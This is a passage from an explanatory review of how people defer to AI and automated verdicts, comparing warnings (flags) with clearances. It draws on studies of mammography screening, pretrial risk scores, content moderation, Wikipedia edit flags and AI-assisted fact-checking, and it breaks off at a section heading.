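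False alarms and misses lowered people's trust ratings by a similar amount, but compliance was lower with the false-alarm-prone aid and reliance was lower with the miss-prone one. People can therefore lose the same amount of trust in a system while changing their behaviour in different ways.

Yamani defines compliance and reliance here as agreement with the aid, though, so the results partly reflect the aid's accuracy. The trust ratings don't have this problem, but they don't measure deference. Yamani reports that lower trust statistically accounted for the effect of mistakes on compliance but not on reliance. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, describe a related hypothesis that people have separate kinds of trust in an aid's signals and in its silences. A single trust rating might miss this difference.

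Other evidence suggests that the danger of a mistake matters more than its type. In the second experiment of Müller's *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), 33 people watched image sequences from railway tracks in which an AI had highlighted everyone it detected. They could compare the highlighted images with the originals, so both misses and false alarms were easy to see. They rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

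| AI's performance | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No mistakes | 95.1 |
| False alarms | 78.8 |
| Misses | 65.3 |
| Misses of people on the track, close to the train | 38.3 |
| Misses of people off the track, far from the train | 80.1 |
| False alarms off the track, far from the train | 81.8 |

People judged misses more harshly than false alarms overall, but not when the missed person was off the track and at least 40 metres away. They made this distinction even though Müller had told them that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess danger. Müller also cites a 2006 experiment by Madhavan and colleagues in which misses and false alarms that people could easily spot had similar effects on trust.

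These results count against the idea that people simply dislike false alarms more than misses. In the earlier experiments, false alarms may have done more damage partly because people saw more of them. In real use, however, most misses are hard to see, because the AI is there to find things that people have trouble spotting themselves.

### Half of the mammograms with cancer

The accuracy of an AI's verdicts changes with the share of harmful items, and reviewers may not adjust their deference correctly. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three Swedish radiologists judge 758 old screening mammograms. Half were from women diagnosed with cancer within two years, a proportion the radiologists did not know. Two of them read each examination and discussed any suspicious ones, first without AI and then, at least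 six weeks later, with the verdicts and marks of a commercial AI. The researchers compared the results with other radiologists' decisions about the same women in ordinary screening.

| | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women not recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and became more willing to recall women, which would be sensible. But the original radiologists were different people, knew about earlier biopsies and symptoms, and were deciding about real patients. Any of these differences could also have affected how readily they recalled women.

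The AI then made the radiologists less likely to call a case suspicious, bringing them closer to how they read in ordinary screening. Individual readers changed 168 assessments from suspicious to normal and only 6 from normal to suspicious. After their discussions, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without AI and found 16 they had previously missed.

The 168 and the 6 don't by themselves show greater deference to clearances. Without AI, 444 examinations were flagged by at least one radiologist, while the AI flagged only 276. The radiologists therefore had many more chances to switch from a flag to the AI's clearance than from a clearance to the AI's flag. Some of the changes may also have come from reading the images a second time.

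Still, the radiologists were following the less accurate type of verdict. In this set, 95% of the AI's flags were right, compared with 76% of its clearances. With cancer in 1% of the women, the same detection rates would have made about 15% of the flags and 99.7% of the clearances right. The radiologists may have trusted the clearances as much as clearances deserve in ordinary screening. Nobody told them which verdicts were wrong, so they had little chance to learn that these clearances were less reliable.

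With AI, the radiologists missed 23 more cancers on balance and recalled 71 fewer healthy women. That trade is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is less than about three times as bad as a needless recall. If 1% of women had cancer and the radiologists' detection rates changed by the same amount, they would avoid about 300 needless recalls for every additional cancer they missed. The same deference could therefore be reasonable in a screening clinic but harmful in a clinic for high-risk patients.

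### What accuracy doesn't explain

People adjust to an AI's accuracy, but usually not enough. In Meyer's 2001 experiment, students partly adapted to how informative the warnings were, but kept responding to uninformative ones until the end. By contrast, participants in *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task* (2001) tended to ignore uninformative cues, but they also ignored weakly informative ones that could have helped a little.

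*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research in which people shifted their criterion in the direction an aid recommended, but less than they should have. Wiczorek and colleagues found a similar shortfall. With the better aids, students reached a *d′* of 2.39 in the last block of trials, but would have reached 3.03 by following every cue. With the worse aids, the figures were 1.46 and 1.93. But people who respond too weakly to both verdicts don't necessarily favour one over the other.

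The two unreliable aids in the gauge experiment allow a fairer comparison because they mirrored each other. One aid's alarms were right 56% of the time, as were the other's silences. Students followed 35% of the false alarms but only 5% of the misses. Judging by the accuracy of the group without an aid, students working alone would have made either mistake about 6% of the time, so inferred acceptance is about 30% for false alarms and close to zero for misses. The students deferred more to flags even though the two verdicts were equally accurate.

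However, the task made misses easier to correct than false alarms. After a missed failure, the needle stayed outside the safe range for at least 18 seconds, which gave students plenty of time to notice it. A student who pressed the button after a false alarm could not take the response back. The students also knew which mistake their aid would make, so those with the miss-prone aid knew they had to watch the gauge.

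This result and the extra checking of clearances in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment suggest that people give flags more weight than equally accurate clearances. In both laboratory experiments, half of the items were targets, and the students had reason to expect many misses. Neither experiment shows what happens when nearly every clearance is right.

Feedback may affect deference even more than the AI's accuracy does. In the gauge experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial, so students learned about misses as reliably as false alarms. Screening radiologists learn about false alarms much sooner than about false clearances, if they ever learn about those. In the example with 10,000 items, a reviewer who discovered all 495 false alarms and none of the 10 false clearances would believe that the clearances were perfect. That reviewer would then consider no evidence strong enough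 to override one, although the right standard was 47 to 1. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same AI, then telling one group about every mistake and the other only about the false alarms. If deference follows the record that reviewers see, the second group should defer more to clearances.

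## The view that reviewers choose the decision that costs them least

On this view, reviewers pick whichever decision is safest or easiest for themselves. Overriding an AI's verdict can expose them to blame, leave a record of the disagreement or take extra work, so they may follow its flags even when they know exactly how often those flags are right. Whether this favours flags or clearances depends on the workplace rather than the AI. If a hospital investigates every dismissed alert, its radiologists should defer more to flags. Staff at an agency that makes them justify every item they block should defer more to clearances.

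People who think that reviewers defer more to flags also appeal to blame, but they assume it comes with any warning. On the view in this section, changing the rules could remove the blame or attach it to the other verdict.

### Judges and risk scores

Courts are a good place to test the view because judges are blamed much more for one kind of mistake than for the other. US judges decide whether a defendant goes free before trial. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, newspapers may report it, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have behaved well. Many courts give judges a risk score with a recommendation. A recommendation to release works as a clearance, and one to detain works as a flag. A judge who cared only about avoiding blame would follow nearly every flag and feel free to override clearances.

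The tools in these studies add up points for things like earlier arrests or missed court dates. Judges can usually see or work out where the points came from, which they couldn't do with a neural network.

Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, examined 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The city's assessment uses seven risk factors to score, from 0 to 25, how likely a defendant is to return to court. It recommended release on recognizance, meaning release without bail or supervision, for 88% of defendants, recommended against it for 9%, and left the choice open for the rest.

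*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where the tool recommended detaining about 16% of defendants. The table shows how often judges in the two cities overrode each kind of recommendation.

| Court and charge | Defendants released | "Release" overridden | "Detain" or "not release" overridden |
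|---|---|---|---|
| New York, violent felonies | 25% | 70% | 4% |
| New York, nonviolent felonies | 42% | 49% | 11% |
| New York, misdemeanors | 78% | 17% | 25% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, all charges | 83% | 12% | 54% |

The override rates mostly depend on how many defendants the judges release anyway, even though New York's felony cases seem to fit the view and the mid-Atlantic city's seem to show the opposite. A judge who ignored the tool and released 83% of defendants at random would override 83% of "detain" recommendations and 17% of "release" recommendations. A judge who released 25% at random would override 25% of "detain" recommendations and 75% of "release" recommendations.

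The two studies also count releases differently. In New York, only release on recognizance counts, so a judge who orders supervision has overridden a "release" recommendation. When the assessment recommended release for people charged with violent felonies, 29% got supervision and 41% got bail or detention. In the mid-Atlantic figures, defendants who were supervised or paid bail also count as released.

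Goh and colleagues warn that New York's judges may not have looked at the assessment. If so, their decisions could have matched it only because both were based partly on criminal history.

The mid-Atlantic judges released 54% of the people the tool had marked for detention, although a crime by any of those released would have been hard to explain. This counts against the view, at least in its simplest form. The judges were also taking a real risk, since among the defendants they released, the high-risk ones were 14.8 percentage points more likely than the low-risk ones to miss court or be rearrested.

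Two points weaken this evidence. The law directs these judges to release most defendants, so detaining too many people could also bring them criticism. And some of the overrides may have been less risky for the judge than they appear. Angelova and colleagues count a defendant as released if bail is set and paid, but a judge who sets bail for a high-risk defendant can point to it later if something goes wrong. Judges had demanded money at the first hearing from 37% of the released defendants in their data.

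The judges did respond to the tool. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the threshold where the recommendation switches from "release" to "detain". The risk score on the judge's report also rises from 5 to 6 at that threshold, so the recommendation may not explain the whole drop. The drop also doesn't show whether "detain" made judges more likely to detain or "release" had been making them more likely to release.

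### One assessment, five boroughs

If the setting determines which recommendations judges defer to, judges who use the same tool in different places should defer differently, as they do in New York. In nonviolent felony cases, Bronx judges overrode 28% of "release" recommendations and 33% of recommendations against release. In the other four boroughs, judges overrode 42% to 61% of "release" recommendations but only 3% to 9% of recommendations against release. For violent felonies, the boroughs hardly differed, and judges everywhere overrode about 70% of "release" recommendations.

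Goh and colleagues found that, after adjusting for charges, criminal history and other characteristics, Bronx and Brooklyn judges were still the most likely to follow "release" recommendations. The tool can't explain this difference. Blame could, but so could differences between prosecutors. Each borough has its own district attorney, and Goh and colleagues cite older research suggesting that prosecutors' requests strongly influence judges.

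How judges treat different charges is a better hint that they worry about blame. New York law requires judges to base their decisions on what will bring the defendant back to court. People charged with violent felonies are more likely than others to return, and 92% of those released after a "release" recommendation attended every court date. Yet judges followed only 30% of "release" recommendations in violent felony cases. Even when defendants had a perfect score of 25, judges released them without conditions in just 39% of these cases. Judges followed 48% of "release" recommendations for assault charges but 11% for firearms charges.

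Fear of bad press would explain these choices, but so would concern for public safety. The law is also less clear than it sounds. Since 2022 it has required judges in all cases to consider a defendant's history with firearms and whether the alleged crime involved serious harm, neither of which is part of the assessment.

Judges also vary widely in how often they override recommendations. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues found that 15% of judges overrode "release" recommendations more than 60% of the time, while 22% did so less than 30% of the time. A judge's area, age and previous occupation helped predict the rate, but half the variation remained unexplained. RAND's key findings cover only "release" recommendations, so they can't show whether judges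 followed these more often than other recommendations.

The judges who most often followed "release" recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as the judges who seldom followed them, but the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Overriding a clearance therefore seems to have given judges little protection against being embarrassed by a defendant's new crime. They may not have known this, since judges don't normally see each other's results.

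### When the public is watching

Elections offer a cleaner test, because they change how much a mistake would hurt the judge without changing the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Judges who became harsher towards everyone before an election would also follow more "detain" recommendations, so the change needn't reflect more trust in the algorithm. But the view requires only that judges follow flags more when releasing someone becomes riskier for them.

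In the earlier mid-Atlantic study, many judges also became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The effect came mainly from the roughly 90% of judges whose overrides were less accurate than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event, but fear of being the next judge in the news would explain it equally well.

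A clearance can protect a judge as well. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, sets out how this might work in a model of bail decisions. Demanding money may leave the defendant in jail, which has some cost to the judge, *C_jail*. Not demanding money may lead to misconduct that the public blames on the judge, at a cost of *C_blame*. If *p_jail* is the chance that the defendant can't pay and *p_mis* is the chance of misconduct, the judge will let the defendant go without money bail when

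*p_mis × C_blame < p_jail × C_jail*

Albright's model assumes that judges face no blame for misconduct by a defendant who has paid bail, so demanding money always protects them from blame. Suppose a judge minds being blamed for misconduct ten times as much as jailing someone, and half of defendants can't pay. The judge will then release without money bail only those whose chance of misconduct is below 5%. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, because the judge can say that the decision followed official advice, the limit rises to 10%, even though the judge's opinion of the defendant hasn't changed.

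Albright tested this in Kentucky, where the state already had a points-based checklist that rated defendants as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law began recommending release without money bail for those rated low or moderate. The ratings did not change, so a judge who already used them learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation. If judges cared only about information, the recommendation should have made no difference.

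Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the law, using high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, as the control group. Decisions not to require money rose by 50% among the low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of this rise may have come from the law's requirement that judges consider the ratings, which they had previously used in about 80% of cases. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, though judges could hardly have learned anything new about these defendants from a rating.

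This is strong evidence that judges deferred to a clearance, but weaker evidence that they did so to avoid blame. They may have been respecting the legislature's wishes. Effort could also have contributed, since judges had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Many judges still overrode it. Before the law, only 32% of all defendants avoided money bail, so even a 50% increase would have left judges requiring it in about half or more of the cases where the state now advised against it.

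Albright also gives an example of blame for overriding a flag. Critics called for the removal of a Milwaukee district attorney over the low bail set for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment.

Scores without a new law behind them may have much less influence. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial that randomized whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, another points-based score. In the preliminary data, seeing it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that the recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate either. A review, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

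A small average effect can hide larger ones that cancel out. The trial gave some hints of this, as the score may have made the judge stricter towards men rated as risky and less harsh towards women. But if judges barely respond to a score on average, most of their agreement with it in a place like New York is probably not deference.

### How jurors judge a missed diagnosis

If a radiologist misses a disease and the patient sues, the AI's verdict may become evidence for either side. Bernstein, Baird and colleagues tested how much that verdict matters in an experiment published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. They asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors and read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Depending on the group, the story involved no AI, an AI that had flagged the abnormality or an AI that had missed it too.

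In one study, 72.9% of participants judged against the radiologist when the AI had flagged an abnormality, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by AZmed, which sells radiology software. About half sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). So a radiologist faces more legal risk from wrongly overriding a flag than from wrongly following a clearance.

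Following a false clearance isn't legally safe, though, because half of the jurors still blamed the radiologist. The safest course is to report an abnormality whenever in doubt, whatever the AI's verdict. The patient may then have an unnecessary scan, but can't sue over a missed bleed. Fear of a lawsuit should therefore make radiologists defer more to flags and less to clearances. This fits how radiologists responded to wrong flags in several earlier experiments, but not the results for the British readers, who missed more cancers when the AI had not marked them.

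Jurors were more forgiving of radiologists when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half of jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did if they were told the AI's false omission rate, the share of its clearances that are wrong. Presumably they thought that if an AI with few false clearances had missed the bleed, it must have been hard to see. Error rates also helped radiologists who had overridden a correct flag, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. A radiologist has a better excuse for dismissing a flag if the AI raises many false alarms.

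The order of work also affects how much people blame a radiologist for a mistake. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 people read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct flag for a brain bleed. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. When the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the flag and then looked again, 53% thought so.

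A hospital could therefore make flags less risky to override by having radiologists read each scan before seeing the AI's result. AJMC (2026), a US healthcare journal, notes that the experiment can't show whether reading twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI had missed the bleed.

Both experiments measured jurors' reactions, which can affect a diagnosis only if the radiologist expects them. There is some evidence that radiologists do. Two radiologists in the Munich aneurysm study mentioned legal reasons for following up flags they doubted, and radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment followed wrong labels somewhat more often when the AI's result stayed in the patient's file.

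### When disagreeing takes more work

Saving effort and avoiding blame can favor different decisions. Following a clearance usually takes less work than following a flag, so reviewers who mainly want to save effort should defer more to clearances, unless dismissing a flag takes even more work than acting on it.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether a little extra work makes people less willing to disagree with an AI. They paid 2,784 people in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. Half the participants also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect. The researchers had written all the suggestions themselves and scored only the last seven, four of which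 were wrong.

People who had to type in a correction marked significantly fewer figures as incorrect. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, because needless corrections fell by more than missed errors rose. When Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and other characteristics, the difference in accuracy disappeared but the drop in corrections remained, which they describe as a weak tendency to avoid work. Typing a number is a small burden, but they suggest it might matter more in a longer task.

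Attitudes to AI mattered more than the extra typing. About 1,230 participants had completed a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Sceptics caught more of the AI's errors than participants with a favourable view of AI. They also rejected more correct figures, but were still more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. This is a problem for the view that costs alone determine reviewers' decisions, since sceptics and enthusiasts faced the same costs.

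A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference, perhaps because it was too small or seemed out of reach. Participants who first saw three wrong suggestions from the AI trusted its later ones about as much as those who first saw three right ones. This fits poorly with the idea that reviewers learn from an AI's mistakes, although three examples without feedback may be too few to learn from.

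The experiment shows that people accept the same suggestion more often when rejecting it takes more work. It has no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much people deferred. It also can't be used to compare flags with clearances, because the AI proposed figures instead of warning about them.

### A Home Office tool that asks for reasons

Some real systems make one answer easier than the other. The UK Home Office uses a rules-based tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what action staff should consider next in a case. A recommendation is similar to a flag because it singles out a person for possible enforcement. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials and other documents about the tool through freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must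 explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

Privacy International argues that officials with targets and a backlog may accept recommendations just because it is less work. The Home Office disagrees that the tool pushes staff in this way. According to a *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees freedom of information in the UK, the Home Office said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. It added that accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger the recommended action, because staff still have to enter it in a separate system.

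Acting on a recommendation is a separate step from accepting it. If that step takes more work than explaining a rejection, rejecting the recommendation may take less effort overall. But an official who only wants to clear it from the screen would still find it quicker to accept.

The two sides also disagree about what the tool is for. Privacy International writes that the training materials mention bail conditions and deportations. The Home Office says that IPIC only recommends which cases to deal with first, not whether to grant bail or approve an application, and the ICO accepted this. But the ICO was deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret, not whether the design makes staff too ready to agree.

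The Home Office could test whether requiring staff to explain rejections affects their decisions by dropping the requirement for a random half of them, or by requiring that half to explain acceptances too. If the requirement makes no difference, both halves should reject the same share of recommendations.

### Reversing the cost

Immigration officials using IPIC must explain why they reject a recommendation to act, while Kentucky judges had to explain why they rejected a recommendation to be lenient. If reviewers choose the less burdensome decision, the first rule should increase deference to flags and the second to clearances. Comparing immigration officials with judges would prove little, but an experiment could test each rule on similar reviewers using the same AI.

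One group of reviewers would have to write a short explanation whenever they overrode a flag, and another group whenever they overrode a clearance. The experiment would need equally difficult items, equally accurate verdicts and a baseline without the AI. If reviewers naturally defer more to one kind of verdict, they should do so in both groups. If only the effort of overriding matters, each group should defer more to the verdict that takes an explanation to override.

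Both explanations may well be partly right, and the same experiment could measure how much each contributes. Suppose that when reviewers must explain overriding a flag, wrong flags reverse 30 percentage points more of their correct decisions than wrong clearances do, and that when they must explain overriding a clearance, wrong flags reverse 10 points fewer. The average, 10 points in favour of flags, would be the reviewers' underlying leaning, and having to explain would add or subtract 20 points. A third group that never had to explain anything could check the result, and should favour flags by about 10 points.

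Researchers need to test effort and blame separately, because writing an explanation involves both. To test blame alone, they could keep the work equal and tell one group that a supervisor will review every flag they wrongly dismiss, and the other group that the supervisor will review every clearance they wrongly reject.

An explanation might also make reviewers think harder, which would be a benefit. Researchers could tell these effects apart by looking at correct and incorrect verdicts separately. Reviewers who are only avoiding work should accept more of both, while those who are thinking harder should accept more correct verdicts but no more incorrect ones.

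## Content moderation, where reviewers mostly see what was flagged

All four views assume that reviewers see both flags and clearances and can overrule either. On large social media platforms, moderators usually see only flags. Software scores every post on how likely it is to break the rules, then removes some, sends others to human moderators and lets the rest through. Nobody at the platform looks at a cleared post unless something such as a user's report draws attention to it. This design makes deference to clearances complete, however much moderators distrust the software.

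Platforms differ in how they divide flagged posts between software and people. *HateBuffer* (2025) cites a transparency report in which X said it automatically handled only 0.25% of posts flagged for hate speech in 2024. That figure does not cover unflagged posts.

User reports bring some cleared posts to moderators, but software can filter the reports too. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, describe a test at Google, where human raters find about 90% of the reports in one queue mistaken. A language model classified 2,700 of the reported items and could have cut the raters' work by 41.5% while still passing on 95.1% of the items that broke the rules.

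If 10% of the sample broke the rules, the model would have discarded about 1,120 items, 13 of them wrongly, so nearly 99% of its clearances would have been right. Google could estimate the misses only because raters still saw every item during the test, whereas in actual use nobody would see the 13 items the filter wrongly discarded.

### What a moderation log can't show

Suppose that software screens 10,000 posts and flags 585, and that moderators who never make mistakes confirm 90 of the flags. The platform can't tell which of these two situations it is in:

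| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 585 | 585 |
| Flags that moderators confirm | 90 (15%) | 90 (15%) |
| Harmful posts that the software clears | 10 | 810 |
| Share of harmful posts caught | 90% | 10% |

The log contains only the first two rows. It records no false clearances in either situation, because the platform learns whether a post was classified correctly only if someone examines it.

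Raising the threshold for flagging usually makes a larger share of flags correct but lets more harmful posts through. A platform that examined only flagged posts would see only the improvement.

Deference to flags also makes the software look more accurate in the log than it is, because the moderator's decision is usually taken as correct. If moderators wrongly confirmed 100 of the 495 false alarms in the table, the log would show 190 correct flags, or 32% of all flags instead of 15%.

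To find false clearances, someone has to examine posts regardless of what the software decided. A platform can do this by sampling cleared posts, and outsiders can sometimes do it too. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, before Twitter became X. About 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's own policy. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. They were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than other tweets (interval −0.4 to 5.6).

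The 80% isn't the software's rate of false clearances, though. Some of those tweets may have stayed up because a moderator dismissed a flag, or because they sat in a queue that nobody had time to read. Twitter didn't necessarily remove all the tweets that disappeared, since users can delete their own. Only 8.6% of the hateful tweets came from accounts that Twitter had suspended by then.

Tonneau and colleagues also looked at how well software could choose tweets for moderators. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the software scored highest. Out of a million tweets, moderators would have to read 32,000 to see roughly 1,450 hateful ones, and they would miss about as many. In a simulation with the number of moderators that Twitter had reported, reviewing the top-ranked tweets prevented only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. The number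 of moderators effectively sets the threshold for flagging in such a queue, so if a platform cuts its staff, some tweets that would have been flagged are in effect cleared, even if the software stays the same.

### The effect of a flag on Wikipedia

On Wikipedia, volunteers can see unflagged edits in the same list as flagged ones, and anyone can undo, or *revert*, either kind. A machine learning system called ORES scores each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be damaging, and a tool called RCFilters puts coloured flags on edits that score above certain thresholds.

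*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) used the thresholds to isolate the effect of the flags on 23 language editions. An edit that scores just above a threshold is about as good as one that scores just below it, but only the first gets flagged. If the share of reverted edits jumps at the threshold, the flag must be responsible. The study used this method, called a *regression discontinuity design*, to compare edits within 0.03 of each threshold, counting reverts within 48 hours. The table gives the estimates for English Wikipedia just below and just above each threshold.

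| Flag | All editors | Unregistered editors | Registered editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | 6% → 17% | 13.5% → 19.2% | 4.6% → 14.3% |
| "Likely damaging" | 25% → 47% | 33.5% → 50.2% | 15.5% → 44.5% |
| "Very likely damaging" | 73% → 80% | – | – |

The figures for all editors come from a separate model, so they don't quite match those for the two groups.

At the two lower thresholds, a flag raised the revert rate more for registered editors than for unregistered ones. Volunteers already tend to be suspicious of unregistered editors, who cause more of the damage, so they probably learn more from a flag on a registered editor's work. Above the "likely damaging" threshold, volunteers reverted the two groups' edits at similar rates.

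But flags didn't reduce every such difference. Among registered editors, a "maybe damaging" flag raised the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for those without a profile page, who are often newcomers, but only from 4% to 7.4% for those with one. At the highest threshold, the flag had a slightly larger effect on unregistered editors than on registered ones. However, bots revert edits above that threshold on some editions, so this result may not reflect human decisions.

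If the jump at the "likely damaging" threshold is treated as inferred acceptance, the flag caused volunteers to revert about 30% of the edits that would otherwise have survived. Not all of this is deference, because a flag can lead a volunteer to open an edit that nobody would otherwise have checked, and they may then revert it on their own judgment.

As with the judges' risk scores, we can't tell from the jump which of the two verdicts caused it. Comparing revert rates before and after Wikipedia introduced the system might settle this, but when TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried, the rates varied too much over time to tell.

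They also checked whether flags led to more unfair reverts, by counting how often a third editor undid a revert. For unregistered editors, the share of reverts undone fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" threshold, which the researchers take as a sign of greater fairness. But flagged edits were also reverted much more often, so an unregistered editor's edit was more likely to receive a revert that was later undone if it was flagged. Multiplying the two rates puts the chance of this at about 1.0% just below the threshold and 1.4% just above it.

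### Fact-checking with an AI's estimate

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment on how people weigh an AI's verdict against their own evidence. In the experiment, 3,501 people in the United States judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. About 65% were. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. In most versions, they also saw an estimate, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, of the probability that the statement was true. A low estimate works like a flag and a high one like a clearance.

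Participants gave the AI too little weight. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often by following it. One version of the task showed only three possible estimates, so the two directions can be compared.

| Estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy from always following the AI | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 81% | 81% | 78% |

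Participants lost about three percentage points of accuracy in both directions, so they seem to have underused flags and clearances about equally. However, accuracy alone doesn't show how often they followed each.

They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The next table compares participants who saw the AI's exact estimate with those who saw none.

| AI's estimate | Change in time per statement | Change in use of outside sources |
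|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 seconds | −7.4 points |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 seconds | −2.9 points |
| Above 75% | −7.0 seconds | −10.6 points |

People cut their checking most when the AI rated a statement as true, which fits the idea that people search less after the AI clears something. But the gap between the top and bottom rows is small enough to be chance. The researchers also estimated how often people's own evidence, without the AI's, would have led to the right answer. That share fell by 2.7 points for statements the AI rated as false and 0.3 points for those it rated as true. This difference is in the opposite direction and could also be chance.

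Participants gave the AI too little weight mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, rather than because they distrusted the AI. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the distrust would have added only 0.1. They note that an earlier study of professional radiologists found the reverse, so professional moderators may not behave like these participants.

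Participants who judged every statement with the AI's help were right 72.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74.9% when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest with its estimates in view. Without those estimates, accuracy was 74.7%.

This resembles a moderation queue and suggests that letting software clear posts without human review can be sensible. But the researchers knew the truth about every statement, so they could work out where the AI did better than people. A platform can't make that comparison if it never examines the posts its software clears.

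Better AI leaves less for people to do. In an August 2026 update to the paper, the researchers calculated that the best arrangement with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search would send 13.9% of the statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. Involving people in the newer arrangement would improve accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### When the absence of a warning looks like approval

People who see warnings on some items may assume that the items without warnings have passed a check. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect for news headlines. In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a notice that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the notice lowered a headline's perceived accuracy by 0.032. Headlines without a notice were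 rated 0.011 higher than the same headlines in a group that saw no notices.

The second experiment used a more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" stamped across the picture. Its 1,568 participants said whether they would consider sharing each headline on social media.

| Headline | Group without warnings | Group with warnings |
|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% |
| False, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% |
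| True, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% |

The warnings made people less willing to share stamped headlines but more willing to share false headlines without a stamp. It was reasonable to trust the unstamped headlines more, because 80% of them were true, compared with half of all the headlines, and participants knew that fact-checkers had examined three quarters of the full set.

Stamping a headline had a much larger effect than leaving it unstamped. By the same calculation as for inferred acceptance, the stamp stopped 46% of people who would have shared a false headline from sharing it, while the lack of a stamp led 9% of those who would not have shared one to do so. This comparison favours flags, since a red stamp is hard to miss and people may have many reasons not to share a headline they believe.

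When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped "TRUE" on verified headlines, people were slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than the group that saw no stamps. Explicit clearances thus kept people from treating a missing stamp as approval. They can still mislead people when they are wrong, as in the mammogram experiment, where "Cancer Absent" messages led people to miss more cancers.

The participants were ordinary readers, and the warnings came from fact-checkers instead of an AI. But the effect could make a platform's false clearances even harder to find, because users who assume that a post without a warning has passed a check may be less likely to report it.

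### Successful appeals and confirmed flags

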